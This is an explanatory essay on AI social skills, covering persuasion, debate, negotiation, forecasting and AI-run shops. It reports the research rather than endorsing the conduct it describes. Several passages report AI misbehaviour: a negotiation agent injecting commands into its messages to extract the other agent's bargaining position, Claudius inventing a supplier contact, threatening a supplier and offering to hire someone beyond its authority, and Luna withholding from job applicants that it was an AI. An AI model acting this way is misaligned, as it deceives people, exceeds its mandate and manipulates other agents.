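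Most importantly, everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger, so nobody could rely on trust they had already earned. When the manager's deputy tells him he has handled something badly, he listens because she has been right before and he knows she likes him.

### When the persuader may be lying

An earlier experiment suggests how an AI's credibility can change over even a short interaction. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

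| Quiz takers | Claude | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the persuader overall | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Followed towards the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Followed towards the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude's lead over human persuaders was largest when they argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers got 55.1% of those questions right when Claude was persuading them and 62.4% when a human was, compared with 70.2% for people who took the quiz alone.

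That lead also shrank as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point with each further question, while the humans did not become less persuasive. At that rate, Claude would be only about 4 points ahead by the tenth question. After Claude argued for a wrong answer and a quiz taker stayed at least 80% sure of the right one, the quiz taker followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Such episodes made almost no difference when the persuader was human.

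It isn't clear why people forgave a person more readily than a machine, especially as they didn't know which they were talking to. One possibility is that Claude's style made its techniques easier to notice, and people began to resist them. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, and another model that read the chats found more repeated phrases in Claude's.

Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek v3, which was no more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first study, although it was better at deceiving. So in early 2025, whether an AI out-persuaded motivated laypeople depended on the model.

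The two teams disagree about why AI persuades. Liu and colleagues linked Claude's success to words expressing complete certainty, such as "totally". Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI systems used fewer such words than people did and were still more persuasive. Different things may sway people's quiz answers and their political opinions, but the conflicting findings are a reason not to treat either explanation as a general law.

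### Formal debates

Competitive debate is a harder setting for a machine because a trained opponent challenges its arguments. *Project Debater APIs* (2021) describes IBM's Project Debater, unveiled in 2019, as the first AI system that could debate human experts on complex topics. In its best-known debate, on preschool subsidies, the audience moved towards the position of its human opponent, Harish Natarajan.

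Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, entered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 written debates of six turns each against 20 experienced debaters. Five people judged each debate without knowing the debaters' identities. The model won 51.2% of the judges' individual verdicts and ranked 6th of the 21 debaters on average score. It beat people on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but only matched them on most matters of substance, such as evidence and originality.

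Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so this is little evidence of what a current model would do. It does suggest that an AI's advantage shrinks when someone is there to argue back. Participants in Hackenburg's experiments heard only one side, and a rival with the same tools could have spent the same 14 minutes countering the AI's arguments.

### Spotting the argument that worked

All these experiments test whether a model can persuade people, which it might do by giving everyone the same large number of facts. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell what will persuade a particular person. It used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters use a symbol called a delta to mark replies that changed their minds.

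The researchers collected 200 discussions that each had one reply that earned a delta and one that didn't. They gave a model the post and both replies, and had it pick the one that earned the delta. In a second task, they gave it the post and one reply, and had it predict the belief, emotion and intention the poster would express next, choosing each from four options.

| Task | Best model | Best person | Average person |
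|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the successful reply | 76.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Predicting belief | 83.0% | 85.0% | 70.0% |
| Predicting emotion | 59.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Predicting intention | 80.5% | 85.0% | 72.5% |

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B was best at picking the reply, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at the three predictions.

The human figures are weak evidence because they come from only three computer science students, who judged 20 pairs of replies and 40 sets of predictions. The best person's 75% means 15 right answers out of 20, and picking the best of three afterwards slightly overstates human performance. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the answer key for the prediction questions, and even after seeing the poster's actual reply, the students disagreed with one another about the emotion in about a quarter of cases or more. The safest reading is that good models are in the same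 range as educated people on these tasks, and that emotion is hard for both.

Always choosing the longer reply gave the right answer 65.5% of the time, which beat the average person and several of the models. Successful replies averaged 242 words and unsuccessful ones 155. Length also seems to go with success when people persuade each other, although the person with the better case may just have more to say. When Zamani and colleagues removed the pairs where the successful reply was far longer, the best model's score fell from 76% to 71%, so it was relying on more than length.

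Explicit reasoning raised the largest Qwen model's score on emotion from 41.0% to 48.8%, but slightly lowered its scores on belief and on picking the reply. The gain on emotion doesn't fit the idea that feelings are best judged by intuition.

### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

Both sides in a negotiation have something to gain and something to hide, and each adapts to the other. AI researchers long used the board game Diplomacy to study this. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, make private deals that they are free to break, then all reveal their moves at once.

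In 2022 a team at Meta reported that its system Cicero had played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league against 82 people. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Cicero's planning program predicted what the other players would do, partly from their messages, and chose moves in response. A language model then wrote messages to fit the plan.

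Much of Cicero's success may be due to its planner rather than its social skill. In 2024 Wichita Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games between Cicero and people and studied the messages. Cicero consistently outplayed the people through strategy but was still weak at persuasion and deception, whereas the best human players win largely by talking.

### Warm agents and tough agents

Language models have since made it easy to build a negotiator by writing instructions. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to do so. Every negotiator ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and faced every other one, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

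In one task, a buyer and a seller haggled over a chair, so every pound the buyer saved was a pound the seller lost. The others, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a candidate, covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading. The manager could make a trade like this with his colleague. She might care a great deal about having her name on the final report, and he would lose nothing by agreeing to it. In return, she could give him the two weeks of handover he needs, which would be little trouble for her.

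The researchers used GPT-4.5 to score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and competitiveness). Warm agents reached more deals, and the agents they dealt with rated the experience more highly. Warm agents got a smaller share of the deals they made, but in the negotiations over several issues they still came out ahead overall, because they made more deals and an agent usually gains nothing without one.

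As a made-up example, suppose a warm agent closes 80% of its negotiations and gets 48 points from each deal, while a cold one closes 60% and gets 55. The warm agent averages 0.8 × 48 = 38.4 points per negotiation and the cold one 0.6 × 55 = 33.

Dominant agents got more for themselves from the deals they made, but they created less value for the two sides together.

These findings are familiar from research on people, but it is a little odd that they also hold between machines, which presumably have no feelings. The most likely reason is that models learned from human writing how people respond to friendliness and pressure.

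One successful entry used a method that would have failed against a human. It slipped commands into its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position, then answered any worse offer with "how am I supposed to do that?", a line from the negotiation trainer Chris Voss. It claimed more value than any other entry, but its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4%. The best all-round entry told its agent to write out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked near the top for value created, value claimed and the other side's satisfaction.

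These results all come from AI agents negotiating with each other. The team also had 259 people negotiate with the agents, but hadn't collected enough data to rank the agents against people.

### Staying friendly without giving in

Negotiation textbooks tell people to be both warm and firm. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (2026), Vaccaro and Curhan argue that few people manage this, because they feel they have to choose between the two, or they get tired or angry and start reacting to the other side. An AI agent can stay warm with somebody who is insulting it, and it carries no grudge into the next negotiation. Vaccaro and Curhan leave open whether people would find such an agent skilful or unnatural.

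Models that keep a steady tone can still bargain badly, though. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested models in simulated bargaining and found that all of them got worse deals when the other side's messages contained informative cues, which should have helped them. Friendly cues made them concede too much. Reaching agreement often wasn't a sign of skill either. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed a deal in 99.9% of cases where one was possible, but scored 0.52 for the share of the available gain it captured, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.69.

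Models agreed readily in other tests too. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), 216 people played a trading game with each other, and several language models played the same game among themselves. Their total gains were similar, but the models accepted most offers, while the people made concessions out of a sense of fairness. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent whose user had budgeted $500 for an iPhone. The agent negotiated the price down from about $1,000 and bought the phone for $900.

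A person who did that would have failed at the one thing the user asked for. Models get much of their final training from people who reward helpful, agreeable answers, which may make the models bad at walking away from a deal.

### Bargaining with people

Few studies have had a strong model negotiate against trained people. *PieArena* (2026) matched OpenAI's GPT-5 against students who had just finished a semester-long negotiation course. They played a recruiter and a candidate settling the terms of a job, and the students had extra coaching on this kind of problem immediately beforehand. Across 40 negotiations, the students got an average of 53.8% of the value and GPT-5 got 46.2%.

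With so few negotiations, a gap of that size could easily be chance, but it could also reflect a real, modest human advantage. Still, GPT-5, which is no longer the strongest model, roughly matched people with several months of training, though nobody in the study was a professional negotiator.

AI models that negotiate well against other machines may not do as well against people. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) notes that models, especially small ones, sometimes get low prices through odd moves that would probably stall with a human seller.

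AI may be more useful between two negotiators than opposite one. People often leave a negotiation with a worse deal than they could have had, because each side hides what it cares about for fear that the other will exploit it. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment's design, a language model stepped in after the pair had struck a deal:

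1. It interviewed each side separately and in confidence about what they wanted.
2. It proposed a revised deal to both.
3. If both accepted, the new deal replaced the old one, and if either refused, the original stood.

Participants adopted the model's proposal 87% of the time. Since anyone could keep the original deal by saying no, the model must usually have found terms that both sides thought were at least as good.

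This takes social ability, because the model has to draw out what people want and find a trade that neither side had seen. The buyer also has to trust the model not to pass her secrets to the seller. The experiment compared negotiations mediated by the model with negotiations that had no mediator, so a good human mediator might have done as well or better, but hardly anyone would hire one to sell a web domain.

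## Can AI foresee what people and societies will do?

A negotiator who makes an offer relies on a guess about how the other side will react. Most social decisions depend on forecasts of this kind, but researchers have mainly tested AI on public events such as elections, wars and interest rates, because anyone can check the outcomes. The best AI systems now predict these events about as well as the best human forecasters. Predicting what will happen to a particular person is much harder, and neither rich data nor modern methods have helped much.

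### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the manager puts the chance that his colleague will resign this year at 80%:

- If she resigns, his score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If she stays, his score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

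If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* = *q*, so a forecaster can't gain by exaggerating. The term *q*(1 − *q*) comes from chance, and even someone who knew every true probability couldn't reduce it.

### Level with the superforecasters

In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that political experts predicted events barely better than chance. He later found a small group, whom he called superforecasters, with a record of unusually accurate predictions about public events. Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Software generates the other half from records such as share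 prices and counts of armed clashes.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* described a disagreement about when AI would match top human forecasters, known as superforecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Cowen seems to have been right. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

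In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives the scores on ForecastBench's own index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Language models with no special tuning | just over 61 |

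AI systems also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup, which the forecasting website Metaculus holds every season. Entrants answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI from the company Preseen came third. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time.

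With only fifty questions, luck matters a lot. A high rank is also less impressive than it sounds, because many entrants answer only a few of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot, made from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a news search, came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

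FutureEval, another Metaculus contest, is a better test. A team of ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", answers the same questions as the bots in the same season, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. Metaculus then combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares the two teams. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question against the Pros in each contest. A negative score means the Pros did better.

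| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scoring is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome a 49% chance when the Pros gave it 60%. With a score of −0.26, the bots would have given it 59.8%. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as this summer's about 94% of the time.

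The best individual forecasters are still human, though. Four of the ten Pros beat each of the 274 bots in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Bots do better when combined, but only with other good bots; a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

These differences hardly matter to most users, because they could never have hired a Pro. Putting a team of superforecasters on a problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

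### Is the tie real?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. It has a financial interest in doing so, but its objections are reasonable.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters answered one set of questions largely alone, though they normally discuss and update their forecasts. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so ForecastBench has to estimate how much harder or easier those were. The Forecasting Research Institute admits that this estimate gets less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. FutureEval doesn't have this problem and also found a near tie, so the old baseline probably isn't the main reason for the result.

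Another worry is that the systems copy the market. For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent price, which is roughly the crowd's estimate of the probability. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested this objection by calculating how well a forecaster would score by simply repeating the market price. That forecaster would get 70.93 points on the market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse. None did clearly better once Dominus allowed for the chance that, among so many entries, a few would score well by luck. The two that came closest to clearly beating it were Cassi's system, at about 76.6, and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, at about 75.6.

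So copying may well explain the scores of many ordinary entries, but it doesn't explain the tie at the top. Even copying the more recent price from the day the forecasts were due would have scored only 72.26.

Simpler systems did depend heavily on the market prices. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Such a model would probably do poorly on private matters, such as whether the manager's colleague will resign, because there is no market to supply a price.

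Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest rates, in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its output, relied heavily on market trackers. In September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The cut came, but moving from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.0064. If it hadn't come, the superforecasters would have had a worse score than the market, 1 against about 0.85.

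The remaining objection is that many questions can be answered largely by looking things up. Good Judgment's example is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. ForecastBench counts this as a market question, although climate records provide much of the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on questions generated from data. FutureEval's spring results fit this pattern. The bots beat the Pros on numerical questions and lost on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though there were only 21 numerical questions and nine multiple-choice ones.

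de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks looking things up is a large part of the skill. He is a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions, and he has since changed his mind (he also works with Preseen). He still believes that models lack the tacit knowledge people get from living. But he now suspects that human forecasters often rely on judgement only because a proper analysis would take too long. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

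His argument works best for events that are documented in writing. There is no published record of who is fed up with whom in the manager's office, so tacit knowledge probably matters more there than in the Cup.

### Matching the best people without seeing far

AI forecasts as well as the best people, but that doesn't mean either can foresee much. Harford explains that a forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't. He concludes that people and computers are both much closer to guessing than to perfection.

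It's hard to know how much of the remaining error anyone could avoid. An index of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. Suppose every event had either an 89% or an 11% chance of happening. Someone who knew these chances exactly would have an average Brier score of 0.89 × 0.11 ≈ 0.098, which is no better than the superforecasters' score. A tie could therefore mean that people and machines are both close to the best accuracy that chance (or chaos) allows, or that they make the same avoidable mistakes.

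Human and AI forecasters seem to make the same mistakes on at least one subject, the speed of AI progress. Alexander reports that the top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did. One miss like this could be chance, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to explain that way. Forecasters rely heavily on how often things have happened before, which is a poor guide when something is changing fast.

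### "What if I apologise?"

The manager wants to know whether his colleague will resign, and also what will happen if he apologises or offers her another project. Conditional forecasts like these are more useful than ordinary ones because they help people choose what to do. Governments need them too, for example to judge how a change in police funding would affect crime.

They are also much harder to score, because nobody sees what would have happened if the manager had chosen differently. If he never apologises, for example, a forecast of what would follow an apology can't be checked.

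Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead to bad advice. In an invented example, managers at a large firm have upset 200 people and apologise mostly to the angriest.

| | Resigned after an apology | Resigned without an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Furious | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mildly annoyed | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

A forecaster who knew only the bottom row would correctly say that people who get an apology are more likely to resign. The manager might then decide not to apologise. That would be a mistake, because an apology makes both furious and mildly annoyed people less likely to resign. The bottom row is misleading because it combines the effect of apologising with the reason for apologising.

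The solution is to split the cases by whatever else affects the outcome, as the table does with anger. Alexander notes that ten yes-or-no factors produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster, but an AI can process them with little computation. This only works if the list includes the factors that matter, so it would miss an old grudge that the colleague holds and nobody has told the AI about.

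About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is now testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which is impossible in a real office. This tests whether AI can reason about causes, but not whether it knows how a hurt colleague will take an apology.

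### Predicting the results of experiments

Social experiments can test how well a forecaster answers "what if" questions about real people. Researchers assign people to treatments at random, so the groups differ only by chance beforehand, and the forecaster can predict the effect before seeing the result.

In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects. A typical experiment might ask people for their views on a policy after they read a message. The researchers had GPT-4 answer each version of the survey as many different Americans, then compared the average answers between versions. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. For unpublished studies, which can't have been in its training data, the correlation was 0.90.

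This is some of the best evidence that a language model can predict how people will react to something new. But a high correlation shows only that GPT-4 predicted which effects would be larger, and it tended to overestimate their size. It was also less accurate on large studies that measured what people did outside a survey. People find the results of such studies hard to predict too. In 2021 Katherine Milkman and colleagues compared 54 programmes meant to get people to the gym, and outside judges failed to predict which would work best.

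The experiments concern the average reaction of a large group. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested predictions about individuals. They had an AI interview 1,052 people for two hours each, then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer a long social survey as that person would. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. So a model can learn a lot about someone's opinions from a long conversation, but this doesn't show that it can predict what will happen to that person over the next few years.

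### Predicting a child's life

The best-known test of predicting individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge. It used a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth, many of them with unmarried parents, through interviews with parents, teachers and the children. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams received data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The teams also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest.

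The organisers measured accuracy by explained variance:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the best scores were 0.23 for whether the family had trouble affording basic things, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether the main carer had lost a job. Even a score of 0.23 means that the typical error was only about 12% smaller than if the team had guessed the average, since √(1 − 0.23) ≈ 0.88.

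A simple formula with four variables, including the mother's education and the child's situation at age nine, did nearly as well as the best entries. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. All the teams failed on the same children, mostly those who did unusually well or badly.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families at length. Some errors were unavoidable with these data because something important happened after the child turned nine or the survey had never asked about it. Others came from variance, because a few thousand families are too few for a flexible model to make stable predictions.

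Later work has not done much better. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to try to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median explained variance was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model was no better than guessing the average.

Some things were fairly predictable, including the teenager's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53). But complex models rarely predicted much better than a formula with a single variable, and their median gain was only 0.01. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and leave open whether the newest ones would do better.

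This doesn't show that people would have predicted these lives more accurately, because nobody gave human judges the same task. Experts usually don't predict better than formulas, so a social worker reading the same files would probably not have done much better. A grandmother might have, because she would know things that weren't in the files.

### Who will have a baby?

A Dutch contest did include newer methods. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which adults aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One version of the contest used official records on nearly six million people, covering things like income, housing and family ties. The other used a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people, but which had asked about their health, their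 relationships and whether they wanted children.

The contest used F1, the same combination of precision and recall as in the study of the robot's tray.

| Prediction | F1 |
|---|---|
| Official records, language model trained on life histories | 0.57 |
| Official records, best model (decision trees) | 0.59 |
| Survey, formula using only people's stated intentions | 0.64 |
| Survey, best model (decision trees) | 0.76 |

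The language model did no better than decision trees, a much older method. The teams built their models in 2024, so a current model might do better. More records probably wouldn't help, since accuracy hardly improved with records from more than about 100,000 people.

The survey model did better partly because births were more common in its sample. But when Sivak and colleagues compared the two best models on the same people, the survey model was still more accurate, though it missed a third of those who had a child.

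Sivak and colleagues also estimated how accurately anyone could predict births. They simulated a population in which everyone's wishes were known and fixed, and only conception, miscarriage and failed contraception were left to chance. The best possible F1 for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births come from failed contraception. The real limit is probably lower, because couples also split up, fall ill and change their minds.

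So predictions could still improve, and people could simply state much of what the records lacked. One question about whether and when someone wanted a child was more useful than decades of official data. The manager, too, might learn more by asking his colleague whether she is thinking of leaving than by studying her file. An AI could ask her the same question, but her answer would help only if she trusted the AI enough to be honest.

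## How does AI fare in longer relationships and real responsibilities?

Trust between colleagues usually takes months to build, but most experiments on AI's social abilities end within an hour. Picking the kindest reply or winning over a stranger doesn't require a model to keep a promise or deal with the results of its advice. Evidence about AI over longer periods comes mostly from a few trials in which companies gave AI systems real jobs, and from cases in which something went wrong.

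### Judging one reply at a time

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocialArena, a test of how language models understand social situations and act in them. Each of its 5,702 scenarios stops at a delicate moment in a conversation. In one, two former colleagues, Alex and Jamie, meet for coffee. Alex's company has just raised money, while Jamie is stuck in a reorganisation and mentions answering emails at two in the morning. The model has to write what Alex thinks is going on in Jamie's mind, and then what Alex says and does.

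Fifteen models competed in pairs. At least three trained annotators compared each pair of anonymous replies, and the majority decided the result. They cast 17,676 votes and had to explain them. GPT-5.1, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 came top with similar scores. (Most of the researchers work for Alibaba and an Alibaba model wrote the scenarios, which may have helped Qwen3-Max.)

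In the annotators' explanations, six of the ten most common subjects were about what the character did, and fewer were about how well the model had understood anyone. Criticism outweighed praise on nearly all the common subjects, especially calming conflicts and seeing matters through. Wang and colleagues conclude that models notice social cues well enough but fail to act on them usefully.

That may be right, but no people wrote replies for the annotators to compare with the models', so the study can't show whether people would have done better. The ranking doesn't help, because it uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two players have ratings *A* and *B*, the first player's expected share of the points is

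1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another should get about 64% of the points. The ratings only compare models with each other, so the top model could have the same rating whether it was far better or far worse than a typical adult.

The criticisms also lack a comparison with people, who often understand a situation and then handle it badly, as the manager would if he saw that his colleague was furious and pressed her anyway. Annotators might have complained just as much about replies that people had written. Researchers could test this fairly easily by adding some human replies to the contests without telling the annotators.

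SocialArena does have a human baseline for judging replies. On 152 comparisons, individual annotators agreed with the experts' verdict 84% of the time. Four language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed 43% to 45% of the time, when random guessing among the four possible verdicts would give 25%. Some of this gap may reflect the annotators' training, since they had learned the same guidelines the experts used. But the gap is large enough to suggest that models are much worse than people at telling which of two replies people would find socially better.

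Each model also wrote only one reply per scenario, so annotators never saw what happened afterward. The guidelines required them to mark down a compromise that would settle a quarrel now but cause trouble later, which meant guessing whether, for example, Alex and Jamie would stay friends.

### An AI shopkeeper that was too nice

Running a shop tests some of what SocialArena leaves out, because the customers come back. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over workplace chat.

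In the first phase, in the spring of 2025, Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and some free items, including a tungsten cube. One asked why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end the discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also missed easy profits. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

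Some of Claudius's mistakes would have damaged a working relationship more than a bad price does. Anthropic reports that it invented a conversation about restocking with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, it responded irritably and threatened to find another supplier. The next morning, it told customers it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never worked out exactly what triggered this behavior. A human colleague who did the same would struggle to get anyone to rely on him again, even if he was charming the rest of the time.

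The second phase used newer Claude models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which was one of the most useful changes. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare.

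Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, another AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, so they lacked the different perspectives that help groups of people.

Claudius remained easy to fool, as three incidents from the second phase show:

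- An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until somebody told them that an American law of 1958 forbids exactly this.
- When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire him as a security guard at $10 an hour. This was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.
- During a vote on a name for the new AI boss, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius believed this and ended up announcing that Mihir himself was the new chief executive.

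Outsiders did at least as much damage. In late 2025, Claudius took over a vending machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, starting with $1,000 and permission to place orders of up to $80, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. The reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

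It would be unfair to conclude too much from this, because dozens of clever people were trying to trick Claudius for fun, and no human shopkeeper faced the same treatment for comparison. Swindlers fool human shopkeepers too, but most people would have asked to see the votes before accepting a new chief executive, and would have been warier of a customer who had tricked them the week before.

The AI improved mainly in honest dealings, where a shopkeeper mostly needs checklists and good records. It still struggled with people who lied. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused much of the trouble, because it led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, better training could make them harder to exploit, though it might also make them less pleasant to deal with.

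### Luna and the late employee

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco, and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which runs on a newer Claude model, designed the shop, chose the stock and hired the staff.

One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The staff handbook Luna had written required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. But Luna lost track of the handbook, and for months it only reminded him about his lateness and arranged more training. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether he was the right person for the job. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the decision.

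Luna's verdict was reasonable, and Andon Labs found that other leading models reached it too when given the same case. The failure was in the months before, as Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, said a human manager would have dismissed the employee much sooner. Patience with someone who is always late is hard on the colleagues who arrive on time and cover for him, even though it can seem kind. A good manager has to notice that strain without being told.

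The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) describes other lapses in the same job. The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed everyone to ask for somebody to come in. Two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division spent about two weeks trying to buy a pair of mugs by email. Payment links failed, some messages got no reply, and the mugs arrived broken. In September the shop was still losing money.

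Hiring raised a problem of honesty. Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that saying so in a job advertisement would put off good candidates before they had read about the role. This shows some grasp of how applicants think, but Luna used it to withhold something many of them would have wanted to know before applying. Starting a working relationship that way could cause problems for a manager later.

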